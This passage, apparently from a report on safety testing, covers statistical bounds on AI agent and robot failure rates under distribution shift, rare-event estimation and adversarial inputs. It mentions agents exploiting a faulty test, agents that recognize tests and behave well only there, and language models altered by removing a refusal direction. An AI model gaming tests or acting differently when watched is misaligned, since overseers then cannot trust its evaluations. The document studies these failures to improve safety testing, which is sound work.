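The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that it is unclear how strongly agents influenced each other in real incidents, because the agents that found the shared messages may already have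 been looking for ways to cheat.

A tester can count each team as one trial, just as a manufacturer can count each sampled warehouse as one trial, but then 3,000 trials require 3,000 teams.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Its 3,000 clean episodes then bound only how often it fails when it has recognized a test. Even simple software can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned emissions controls fully on only during those tests.

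An agent that responds to signs of the test itself creates a problem similar to that of the two warehouses, but harder to fix. A tester who learns about wet floors can add them to the test, but to fix this problem the tester has to remove the signs and may not know what they are. For example, a simulated camera image could lack the noise of a real one, or a test request could be unusually tidy. Mixing hidden tests into normal operation reduces the risk, but the agent may still have noticed the tests even if the result is clean.

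None of the statistical corrections for distribution shift can by themselves handle an agent that recognizes tests. They all require a limit on how much behaviour in use can differ from behaviour in testing, and such an agent can be perfectly safe in testing and fail every time in use.

### Adding an allowance for the gap

When the two distributions differ by a limited amount, a tester can add that amount to the bound. Vincent and colleagues compare the distributions of costs in simulation and in reality. For each cost level, they take the share of simulated episodes at or below that level and subtract the share of real episodes at or below it. The allowance κ is an upper limit on the largest difference. It covers only shifts towards higher costs, because lower costs than expected cannot break an upper bound.

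If an episode can only succeed or fail, κ limits how far the failure probability in use exceeds the one in the test. The corrected bound is the sum:

p in deployment ≤ ε + κ

With κ = 0.01, the 95% confidence bound on the failure probability after 3,000 clean episodes rises from 0.001 to 0.011. Running more episodes reduces only the 0.001. To show a failure probability of at most 0.001 in use, a tester needs κ to be below 0.001. If κ is 0.0005, the test takes about 6,000 clean episodes.

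The corrections for costs work similarly. In the running example, at most 0.1% of new episodes cost more than the most expensive of the 3,000 in the test. With κ = 0.01, this limit rises to 1.1%. To bound the expected cost, we assume that another 1% of episodes have the maximum possible cost. If that maximum is a million euros, the bound rises by almost €10,000, even if a typical episode costs only a few euros.

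Even a small shift matters if the tester ignores it. Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.0005 in the test and 0.0015 in use. The 3,000 test episodes then have a 22% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester reports a bound of 0.001, which is too low for the robot in use. The tester therefore has a 22% chance of reporting a false bound, instead of 5%.

Vincent and colleagues checked the correction on the simulated Ant by varying the randomness of its starting position. They tried allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 for the increase in failure probability. Whenever the actual increase was within the allowance, the corrected bound held at least as often as guaranteed. They could measure the actual increase because the changed environment was also a simulation, which they ran 10,000 times, but a manufacturer cannot do this with the real world.

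They suggest choosing κ from past experience or by comparing simulated runs with real ones. For rare failures, the comparison is nearly circular, because a tester with 299 clean trials from the deployment distribution already has an upper bound of 0.01 on the failure probability in use, without a simulator. That is lower than the corrected bound of 0.011. The paired trials of Badithela and colleagues also need real environments from the deployment distribution, so they can correct a simulator's errors but cannot show whether customers' warehouses resemble the sampled ones.

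Past experience provides separate but limited evidence that deployment resembles the test. Suppose a manufacturer has compared test and use for 20 earlier robots and found a gap below 0.01 each time. If the new robot is like a random draw from the same series, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that its gap is 0.01 or more is still about 14%. A new type of robot, or a first product, would have no such record.

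### Multiplying by a probability ratio

An engineer who updates a policy knows both versions and can compare them directly. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use this to bound the failure probability of the new policy before it has run even once. They assume that both policies choose partly at random. The ratio ρ is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any action more likely than the old one did, over all states. If the environment is unchanged and episodes last T steps, then:

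p of the new policy ≤ ε · ρ^T

With ρ = 1.01, no action becomes more than 1% more likely. Over 100 steps, the bound grows by a factor of 2.7, from 0.001 to 0.0027. But after about 695 steps it reaches 1 and gives no information. The warehouse robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, so even a bound of 0.01 would require ρ to be at most 1.0023.

The proof starts from the probability of a single episode, which is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probabilities of the action and the next state. An update changes only the action probabilities. Each of these T probabilities grows by a factor of at most ρ, so the episode's probability grows by a factor of at most ρ^T. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all episodes that end in failure, so it also grows by a factor of at most ρ^T.

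States and actions are usually continuous, so the probability of any exact episode is zero. Cloete and colleagues therefore work with sets of states. They calculate the probability that an episode passes through a given series of sets, one per time step, and prove by induction that each step contributes at most one factor of ρ. They then add up the probabilities of all the separate series that count as failures.

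The same proof covers changes in the environment. If every starting state is at most 20 times as likely in use as in the test, the bound grows by a factor of 20, as in the wet-floor example. This factor applies only once, however long the episode is. A change in the dynamics acts at every step, so its factor compounds, as it does for a changed policy.

The ratio must be finite, which rules out anything that had no chance of happening in the test. If wet floors had no chance of occurring in the test but can occur in use, the ratio is infinite and no bound follows. The same happens if the tested policy always picks one action in a given state and the new policy can pick another.

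The bound is also very conservative. It is exact only if the new policy makes every step towards every failure more likely by the full factor ρ. If a collision depends on a single bad decision among 100, its probability rises by a factor of at most ρ, but the bound allows for ρ^100. Cloete and colleagues point out that probabilities must add up to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The bound doesn't account for this and scales up every probability.

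### How the ratio bound performed

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. They first trained a cautious policy and sampled about 10,000 episodes. The episodes gave an upper bound of 0.009 on the failure probability, with an allowed error rate of one in ten million.

The experiment kept T low by having the robot decide only a tenth as often as in the simulator's default setting and by cutting the maximum episode length from 100 decisions to 21. The bound then reached 1 at a ratio of about 1.25. With 100 decisions and the same starting bound, it would have reached 1 at a ratio of about 1.05.

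They then wanted a faster robot. To enforce the chosen ratio, their program replaces the new policy's preferred action probabilities at every step with the closest ones that respect it. In one version, they trained the fast policy without regard to the hazard and added the restriction afterwards. In the other, they trained it with the restriction in place.

Each setting ran for 1,000 test episodes. As the ratio increased from 1 to 1.25, the bound calculated in advance rose from 0.009 to 1, while the upper bounds from the test episodes stayed at around 0.025. The test bounds start above 0.009 because they use a tenth as many episodes as the advance bound. For the policy that trained under the restriction, the test bound was still 0.025 at a ratio of 100. The other policy became much more dangerous at that ratio, and its average path led through the hazard.

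The gain in speed within the useful range was small. At a ratio of 1.12, the failure probability was guaranteed to be at most 0.1, and the average successful episode was 2.1% shorter than with the cautious policy. At a ratio of 100, the policy that trained under the restriction was 14.3% faster, but only the test episodes provided evidence of its safety.

An engineer who can safely run 1,000 episodes of the new policy should therefore prefer a fresh test. The ratio bound is useful when those episodes would be dangerous, for example while a physical robot is still learning. For an updated policy, ρ comes from the program that enforces it. For changed starting conditions, the engineer might get it from existing customers' records. For changed dynamics, the engineer would need to know how much more likely every transition has become, but nobody can write those probabilities down, which is why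 the engineer tested by simulation.

### Predictions that allow for shift

*Conformal prediction* applies related ideas to a single episode already under way. A program predicts how the rest of the episode will go, and the tester records how wrong its predictions were in earlier episodes. If a new episode comes from the same distribution, its prediction error will probably be smaller than one of the largest recorded errors. A monitor can then warn the operator if a prediction error of that size would mean a failure.

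*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to episodes from a different distribution, assuming a limit on the distance between the two distributions. One such distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

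In one example, a simulated F-16 has to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. The program observes the first 100 time steps and predicts the next five. Random noise in the height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the earlier flights and 3.5 feet in the new ones. The allowed distance between the distributions of earlier and new flights is 0.142, and the accepted error rate is 20%.

The uncorrected method sorts the errors from 2,000 earlier flights and uses the 1,601st smallest as its safety margin. The corrected method adds the allowed distance of 14.2 percentage points to the required 80% and uses the 1,885th smallest error. In 50 repetitions with 100 new flights each, only the corrected version reached the intended 80%.

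This is the same kind of addition as with κ, and it has the same weakness for rare failures. The allowed distance must be smaller than the accepted error rate, because otherwise no recorded error is large enough. A guarantee that fails in at most one episode in a thousand can only tolerate a distance below 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the true distance is often not known exactly beforehand, so engineers have to treat it as a setting that controls how cautious the method is.

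*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measured the distance in its case studies, and in every one it was much greater than the method allows. With an accepted error rate of 10%, no permissible setting would have covered the shift, and the predictions missed the 90% target in nearly all cases. Even new data from familiar conditions exceeded the limit. Some of that distance may come from the measurement, because two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly. But an engineer trying to show that a real shift is small enough would face the same difficulty.

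Sampling from the deployment distribution avoids the need for a limit. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a policy that a safety filter has changed. It draws new starting states from the deployment distribution, runs the changed policy from each and counts the failures. With 3,000 episodes and no failures, the bound is again 0.001, without an added term or multiplier. It is still difficult to obtain such episodes before the system is in use.

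### Evidence from staged release

Manufacturers can reply that they don't need all the evidence beforehand, because they can release a few robots, observe them and release more if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had by then completed more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number only a thousand. Those tests cannot support a claim about the aircraft's whole lifetime, but they only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet. Safe flights in that period then help to justify the next six months with a larger one.

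*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since developed a version for self-driving cars, called *confidence bootstrapping*. Limiting the early releases keeps the risk small while the evidence is still weak. It is also the only approach here that collects episodes from real use, so nobody has to guess beforehand what real use will be like.

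Growth in deployment can be very slow if test episodes are the only initial evidence. Suppose a manufacturer accepts at most a 5% chance of any failure in each stage. After 3,000 clean episodes, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.001, so the first stage can have only 51 episodes. If those are clean, the next stage can have 52. Each stage adds about 1.7% to the total, so reaching 30,000 episodes takes about 136 stages, even without a correction for computing the bound so often. The argument for aircraft allows faster growth because it also counts evidence from the development process that the software may contain no faults.

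Early use may also differ from later use. The first customers for a warehouse robot may have new buildings and well-trained staff, and a release in summer provides no episodes on icy loading ramps. Software updates between stages also change the policy. A safe first stage is therefore evidence about the second only if the manufacturer can argue that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines such an argument for self-driving cars that move from city A to city B, or from one software version to another. The assessor states a probability that B is at least as safe as A. If this probability is high enough, safe driving in A can be enough without tests in B. If it is only 80% and the assessor wants 95% confidence, the cars must also drive many miles in B, because even perfect knowledge of A would leave too much doubt.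 Like κ and ρ, this probability has to come from knowledge about the two cities, not from miles driven in A.

Combining data from tests and use can also hide a shift between the two. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) starts with an estimate from test results, assuming that the tests represent real operation, and updates it with data from use. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 test episodes without failure and then fails in 3 of its first 100 episodes in use. Pooling all 3,100 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure probability, while the 100 episodes from use alone give 7.6%.

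The three failures are strong evidence that the test was not representative. If the failure probability in use were 0.001, fewer than one in 6,000 sets of 100 episodes would contain three or more failures. The manufacturer should withdraw the bound obtained from the test instead of averaging it with the new results.

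## Rare failures and the number of episodes needed

Even if deployment conditions match the test conditions exactly, an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability allows about 1,000 failures in a million episodes. A company with 500 delivery robots that each complete 100 episodes a day runs a million episodes in 20 days.

The tester can lower the ceiling with a longer test. The table shows how many clean episodes it takes, at 95% confidence, to support different claims about a million episodes of use:

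| Claim about a million episodes | Ceiling on p | Clean test episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 expected failures | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| At most one expected failure | 0.000001 | about 3 million |
| A failure is no more likely than not | 0.0000007 | about 4.3 million |
| At most a 5% chance of any failure | 0.00000005 | about 58 million |

The last three tests are longer than the deployment, and the proportions are the same for a deployment of any size. To rule out a greater than even chance of a failure during deployment, a tester needs over four times as many clean episodes as the deployment will contain.

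*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million test miles without an accident.

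### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues showed that the problem already affected agents of the time. Among other cases, they tested a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom that has to stay standing for up to 1,000 steps. Each episode starts from a random standing pose and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. They trained five such agents for just under 300,000 episodes each, after which the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

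A test of 3,000 episodes would have a 97% chance of showing no falls, since (1 − 1/110,000)^3,000 is about 0.973. The resulting upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability would be correct, because the true probability is about 110 times lower, but the humanoid would still fall about nine times in a million episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training.

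Random testing is also a poor way to identify the most reliable agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. By the end of the random tests, 36 had never failed, so the tests could not show which of those was the most reliable. The last version was not a safe choice either, because reliability fluctuated during training. The humanoid fell too rarely for training to reduce its falls steadily.

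### Searching with a failure predictor

To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the starting condition, how likely an episode is to fail, and then ran the agent only from starting conditions that looked dangerous. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on episodes recorded during the agent's training, when weaker versions failed much more often. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions, which lets it distinguish weak versions from strong ones.

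The predictions for the finished agent may be much too high or too low, but the search only needs a correct ranking of starting conditions by risk. If a crouched pose is ten times as risky as an upright one for both weak and strong versions of the agent, the network can learn this from the weak ones.

For the humanoid, the search draws 10,000 random poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. The second test case was a simulated car on randomly generated race tracks, where hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets:

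| Starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Chosen with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Finding a fall by the humanoid took 77 hours on average with random poses and six minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train.

A simpler search restarts the agent from every condition that caused a failure in training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. But one of the five agents had learned to cope with all of those conditions and still fell when started from others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the predictor, which is not enough if the finished agent fails in ways very unlike those of earlier versions.

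A successful search proves that a failure exists but does not show how common it is. The humanoid fell once in about 33 guided episodes only because the search picked the most dangerous of 10,000 poses for each episode.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* lets a tester run mostly dangerous episodes and still estimate the failure probability. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf in 0.1% of a warehouse robot's episodes. The robot hits the person in 10% of these encounters and never fails otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. A test of 1,000 ordinary episodes would include about one encounter and would have a 90% chance of ending without a failure.

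In a simulator, the tester can make a person step out in half of all episodes. The distribution that the tester samples instead of the ordinary one is called the *proposal*. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 500 now include an encounter and about 50 fail. Encounters are 500 times as common as they should be, so each of these failures has to count for 500 times less. Its *weight* is the episode's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the proposal:

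0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

The estimate is the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of episodes, 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct failure probability.

The same calculation works for any number of different episodes. Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of episode x and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. A sampled episode contributes P(x)/Q(x) if it fails and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is:

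Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = p, summed over all episodes x that fail

Q cancels out, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. This requires only that the proposal give every possible failure some chance of appearing. If Q(x) is zero for some failure, the sum omits that failure and the estimate is too low on average.

A good proposal greatly improves precision. The number of failures in the example varies by about 7 around its average of 50, so the estimate is typically off by about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 episodes to be as precise.

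Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to build a proposal distribution, keeping each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, or a similar power, and discarding the rest. They then counted the episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. The estimate took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for the search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure in the right proportion.

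### Unbiased and still far too low

Suppose the warehouse robot also fails whenever low sunlight hits its camera at a certain angle, which happens in another 0.1% of episodes, so its true failure probability is 0.0011. The tester does not know about the glare, and the proposal includes it in only one episode in 100,000.

A test of 1,000 episodes now has a 99% chance of containing no glare. The estimate is then about 0.0001, one eleventh of the true value. In the other 1% of tests, usually one episode has glare. Its failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, roughly 90 times the true value. The estimate averages exactly 0.0011 over all tests, so it is unbiased even though it is badly wrong nearly every time.

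A typical result would also look precise, because the test contains about 50 failures, all with the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that observed weights cannot certify that the proposal covers unobserved failures.

In this example, 3,000 ordinary episodes would have had a 96% chance of revealing a failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running an ordinary test alongside the weighted one and using the ordinary estimate if that test finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes needed.

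Another precaution is to draw each episode from the ordinary distribution with probability one half and from the proposal otherwise. Every possible failure is then at least half as likely as in an ordinary test, so no weight can exceed 2. If 3,000 such episodes produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.002 at 95% confidence, wherever the failures are, compared with 0.001 for 3,000 ordinary episodes. Importance sampling saves episodes when the tester has some idea of where the failures are. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed upper bound of ε still takes about 3/ε episodes.

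Uesato and colleagues could check that their proposal distribution had not missed an important kind of failure because they had also run the humanoid for 20 million ordinary episodes. A manufacturer that could run that many episodes would not need importance sampling.

### Importance splitting

*Importance splitting* keeps the ordinary distribution but copies episodes that are getting close to a failure. Suppose a collision has a probability of one in a million, and a robot has to pass through five increasingly dangerous situations before it happens. It might first come within two metres of a person, then within one metre, and so on. If one episode in ten gets from each stage to the next, the probability of a collision is the product of six factors of 0.1:

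p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(collision | stage 5)

The tester starts 1,000 episodes, and about 100 reach the first stage. The simulator saves the state of each one when it gets there and continues it ten times with new random numbers, so about 1,000 episodes continue toward the second stage. After six rounds, the tester has run about 6,000 partial episodes and has an estimate for each factor. Ordinary sampling would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of observing at least one collision.

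In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe a version that does not need fixed stages. It scores each sample by its closeness to failure and uses the scores so far to set the next threshold.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save an episode partway through and continue it with different random numbers, which is impossible with a physical robot. It also requires a score that rises before a failure. If the score is misleading, the tester copies harmless episodes, and if failures come without warning, splitting offers no advantage.

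Splitting is convenient with language models because the saved state is the text so far. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at regular intervals and sort its unfinished texts into groups. They copy texts in groups that have few and drop some from crowded groups. They divide the group's total weight among the copies, which keeps the estimate unbiased however they form the groups.

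They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. In a reference run of a million stories from one prompt, about one in 80,000 was toxic. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. When they formed the groups at random, 91% of the estimates were zero. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because it is hard to tell from a story's opening how it will end. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity later worked best. It was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the estimates still varied by more than the probability itself.

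### Deliberately unsafe versions of a language model

In much recent work on language models, an episode is one answer to a fixed query. The answers vary because the model chooses each word partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but with random sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

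The risk of rare harmful answers can be estimated with fewer samples by sampling from an unsafe version of the same model, called the proposal. Comparing the original model's internal activations for harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction while the model answers makes it refuse less often. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

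A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the original model's harmful answers, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength on a tenth of the questions. They can also mix in the original model's word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words.

With 500 to 1,000 samples per question, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, which is 10 to 20 times as many. This comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures, because it leaves out questions for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful answer. Even if none of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is still 0.0003. For one question, the paper estimates Phi-4's risk at five in a trillion, which 10,000 answers could not confirm.

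Liu and colleagues found that this method can give estimates that are too low. They applied it to their story model and lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as failures. At the original threshold, the average estimate was within about 3% of the reference. At the lowest threshold, it was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from splitting stayed within about 14% of the reference. A tester could build a new proposal for the new definition, but would first have to know that the old one missed some failures.

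Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events by training the model's weights to make the event more common. At a probability of one in a billion, an ordinary sample would need about 100 billion answers for a typical error of 10%. They avoided needing such a large sample by choosing events they could check another way, such as a particular word appearing in a text of up to 50 words or word fragments. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step, so they could add up the word's chances of appearing, even in texts where it never did.

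For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used 128 samples per estimate after training. On average over the events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The method was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But checking estimates this way is harder for realistic failures, because the probability of one word doesn't show whether an agent has deleted an important database.

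Each of these estimates applies to one exact query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions without trying to get around the safeguards. In one case, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the second model that judges which answers are harmful can make mistakes.

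### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A few of the many different queries that users send to a deployed model may carry most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They determine the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries.

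The forecast assumes that if the worst risk among n queries is 10^(−a), every tenfold increase in n multiplies a by the same factor. Suppose the worst risk is 10^(−6) among 100 queries and 10^(−5) among 1,000. The factor is then 5/6, so the forecast is about 10^(−4.2) for 10,000 queries and 10^(−3.5), or one in 3,000, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each risk p to −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.

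The pattern comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training.

To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and calculated how likely each query was to make a model produce one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

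The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

In these experiments, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries. Unlike the zero-failure bound, the forecasts have no proven limit on how often they will be too low for another model or set of queries. Importance sampling and splitting guarantee only that their estimates are correct on average, so most of the estimates can still be too low.

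In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues assume throughout that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen queries from their own risk estimates. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random into 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of a question in the test, so the task was much easier than predicting the risk of new questions.

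### A failure set off by one exact input

Suppose a software fault makes a warehouse robot drive into the shelves whenever it scans one particular 20-digit pallet code. If one episode in 100,000 involves that pallet, a test of 3,000 episodes has a 3% chance of finding the fault, while a test of 300,000 has a 95% chance.

None of the faster methods helps here. Earlier versions of the robot may have had the same fault, but they encountered the code just as rarely during training. Importance sampling can draw the code more often only if the tester already suspects it, and there are 10^20 possible codes. Splitting needs a score that rises as the robot approaches the failure, but a code with 19 correct digits is as harmless as any other wrong code.

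The methods for language models have the same difficulty if a model misbehaves only after one exact, long input. An unsafe version of the model gives more harmful answers to the query it receives, but it does not produce the input that triggers the misbehaviour. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries also fails, because the fault does not affect their risk. Even when several inputs can trigger a rare output, they are hard to find. According to Parulekar and Liu, methods that search among possible inputs often find none for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero.

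If the code never appears in ordinary use, the failure probability is practically zero, and a bound of 0.001 is correct despite the fault. But the bound gives no protection against an attacker who knows the code and shows it to the robot.

### What severity adds

A failure probability doesn't reflect how severe the failures are, so ranking systems by it can put them in the wrong order. Suppose robot A scratches a shelf in one episode in 1,000, at a cost of €100, and robot B injures someone in one episode in 100,000, at a cost of €1 million. Robot A's failures cost an average of €0.10 per episode and robot B's cost €10. Yet if each robot is tested for 3,000 episodes, there is a 95% chance that robot A fails at least once and a 97% chance that robot B never fails. A tester who only counted failures would therefore usually prefer robot B, even though its failures cost 100 times as much on average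 per episode.

One remedy is to set a separate limit on the probability of each type of failure. A limit of 0.001 might be acceptable for scratches, and 3,000 episodes without a scratch would support it. For deaths, the buyer may demand a limit of one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million episodes without a death. The most serious failures therefore need the most episodes, unless the tester can use a good proposal distribution to make them more common in the sample.

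Estimating the average cost directly is even harder. The number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of the largest possible cost. In Uesato and colleagues' example of the self-driving car, a crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving, which they calculate multiplies the number of trips needed by 10^16.

Severity also affects which kind of error matters more. Overestimating the failure probability may lead the manufacturer to waste money on unnecessary precautions, while underestimating it may lead to deaths. Parulekar and Liu therefore score estimation methods with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In their experiments on small language models, a splitting method generally did better than the strongest alternative when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the alternative could do better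 because it tended to overestimate.

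## Why the bound does not cover an attacker

An attacker who knows the one pallet code that makes the robot fail is an extreme case. Attackers can also exploit faults that are much more common but still compatible with a bound of 0.001.

Let x be the starting condition of an episode, or any other input that someone could choose, and let f(x) be the probability that an episode with that input fails. The failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the test distribution. The test bounds only this average, but an attacker looks for the input with the highest f(x) instead of drawing x from the test distribution.

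### What a low average implies

A low average does limit how common dangerous inputs can be. Markov's inequality states that for any threshold a between 0 and 1:

P(f(x) ≥ a) ≤ p/a

If p is at most 0.001, no more than 0.2% of episodes can have inputs on which the robot fails at least half the time. A larger share would push p above 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. Similarly, inputs that always lead to failure can have a total probability of at most 0.001.

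Suppose the warehouse robot always crashes when a pallet stands at a certain angle across the aisle, which happens in one episode in 2,000, and never fails otherwise. Then f is 1 on a set of inputs with probability 0.0005 and 0 everywhere else, so p is 0.0005. A test of 3,000 episodes has a 22% chance of including no such pallet, in which case the test gives a bound of 0.001, which is correct. If staff leave pallets at random angles, the robot will crash in about one episode in 2,000, but an attacker can make it crash every time by turning a pallet to that angle.

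A longer test lowers the possible total probability of inputs that always lead to failure (f = 1), but does not rule them out. After three million clean episodes, that probability can be at most one in a million. A set of inputs with a small probability can still be very large. If all 20-digit pallet codes are equally likely, a set with probability 0.0005 contains 50 million billion codes.

### Failures close to ordinary inputs

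Attackers often cannot choose inputs freely. Someone who can only alter a camera image slightly needs a dangerous image close to the one the camera would have taken. But when inputs have many dimensions, even rare failures are often close to ordinary inputs.

Take an image that consists of d numbers and add random noise to each of them, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy fails on a fraction μ of these noisy images, with μ below one half, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* limits how far away the failures can be. At least half of the noisy images have a failure within a distance of:

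−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this value is −3.09, so the distance is about 3.1σ.

Each of the d numbers in the noise vector adds about σ² to the vector's squared length, so its typical length is σ√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the noise vector is about 55σ long, roughly 18 times the distance to the nearest failure.

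Suppose, for example, that the policy fails whenever the noise in the first of the d numbers exceeds 3.09σ, which happens 0.1% of the time. In a typical noisy image, the noise in that number is close to zero, so an attacker has to raise it by about 3.1σ to cause a failure. Random noise moves the image much further than that, but the movement is spread over thousands of directions and hardly any of it is towards the failures. The failures in this example fill one side of a flat boundary. According to the inequality, no other shape with the same probability is further from a typical noisy image.

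Lowering the failure rate increases this distance very slowly. At one failure in a million it is 4.8σ, and at one in a billion it is 6σ.

The inequality applies to noisy images, not the original. In principle, all the failures could lie in a distant shell around the original, where the noise is unusually large. The original would then be safe from small changes, but typical noisy versions of it would not.

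Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared random noise with deliberate searches for errors around original images. In one case, a classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noise had a typical length of 31.4. A deliberate search found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189 from the original, about 166 times closer. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such image would have been at 0.246. A search that accepted any wrong label found a misclassified image at 0.024.

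They also tested five classifiers by searching for errors near noisy images. The distances from the images to the errors were close to the limit that the inequality sets, so these classifiers could not become much more robust near noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

A clean test gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but the inequality needs a lower limit. The test therefore does not prove that such failures exist, since a policy that never fails would also pass. The test also cannot rule out failures at any distance from an input, however small. Failures could occupy tiny regions with a negligible total probability, spread so finely that every input has one next to it.

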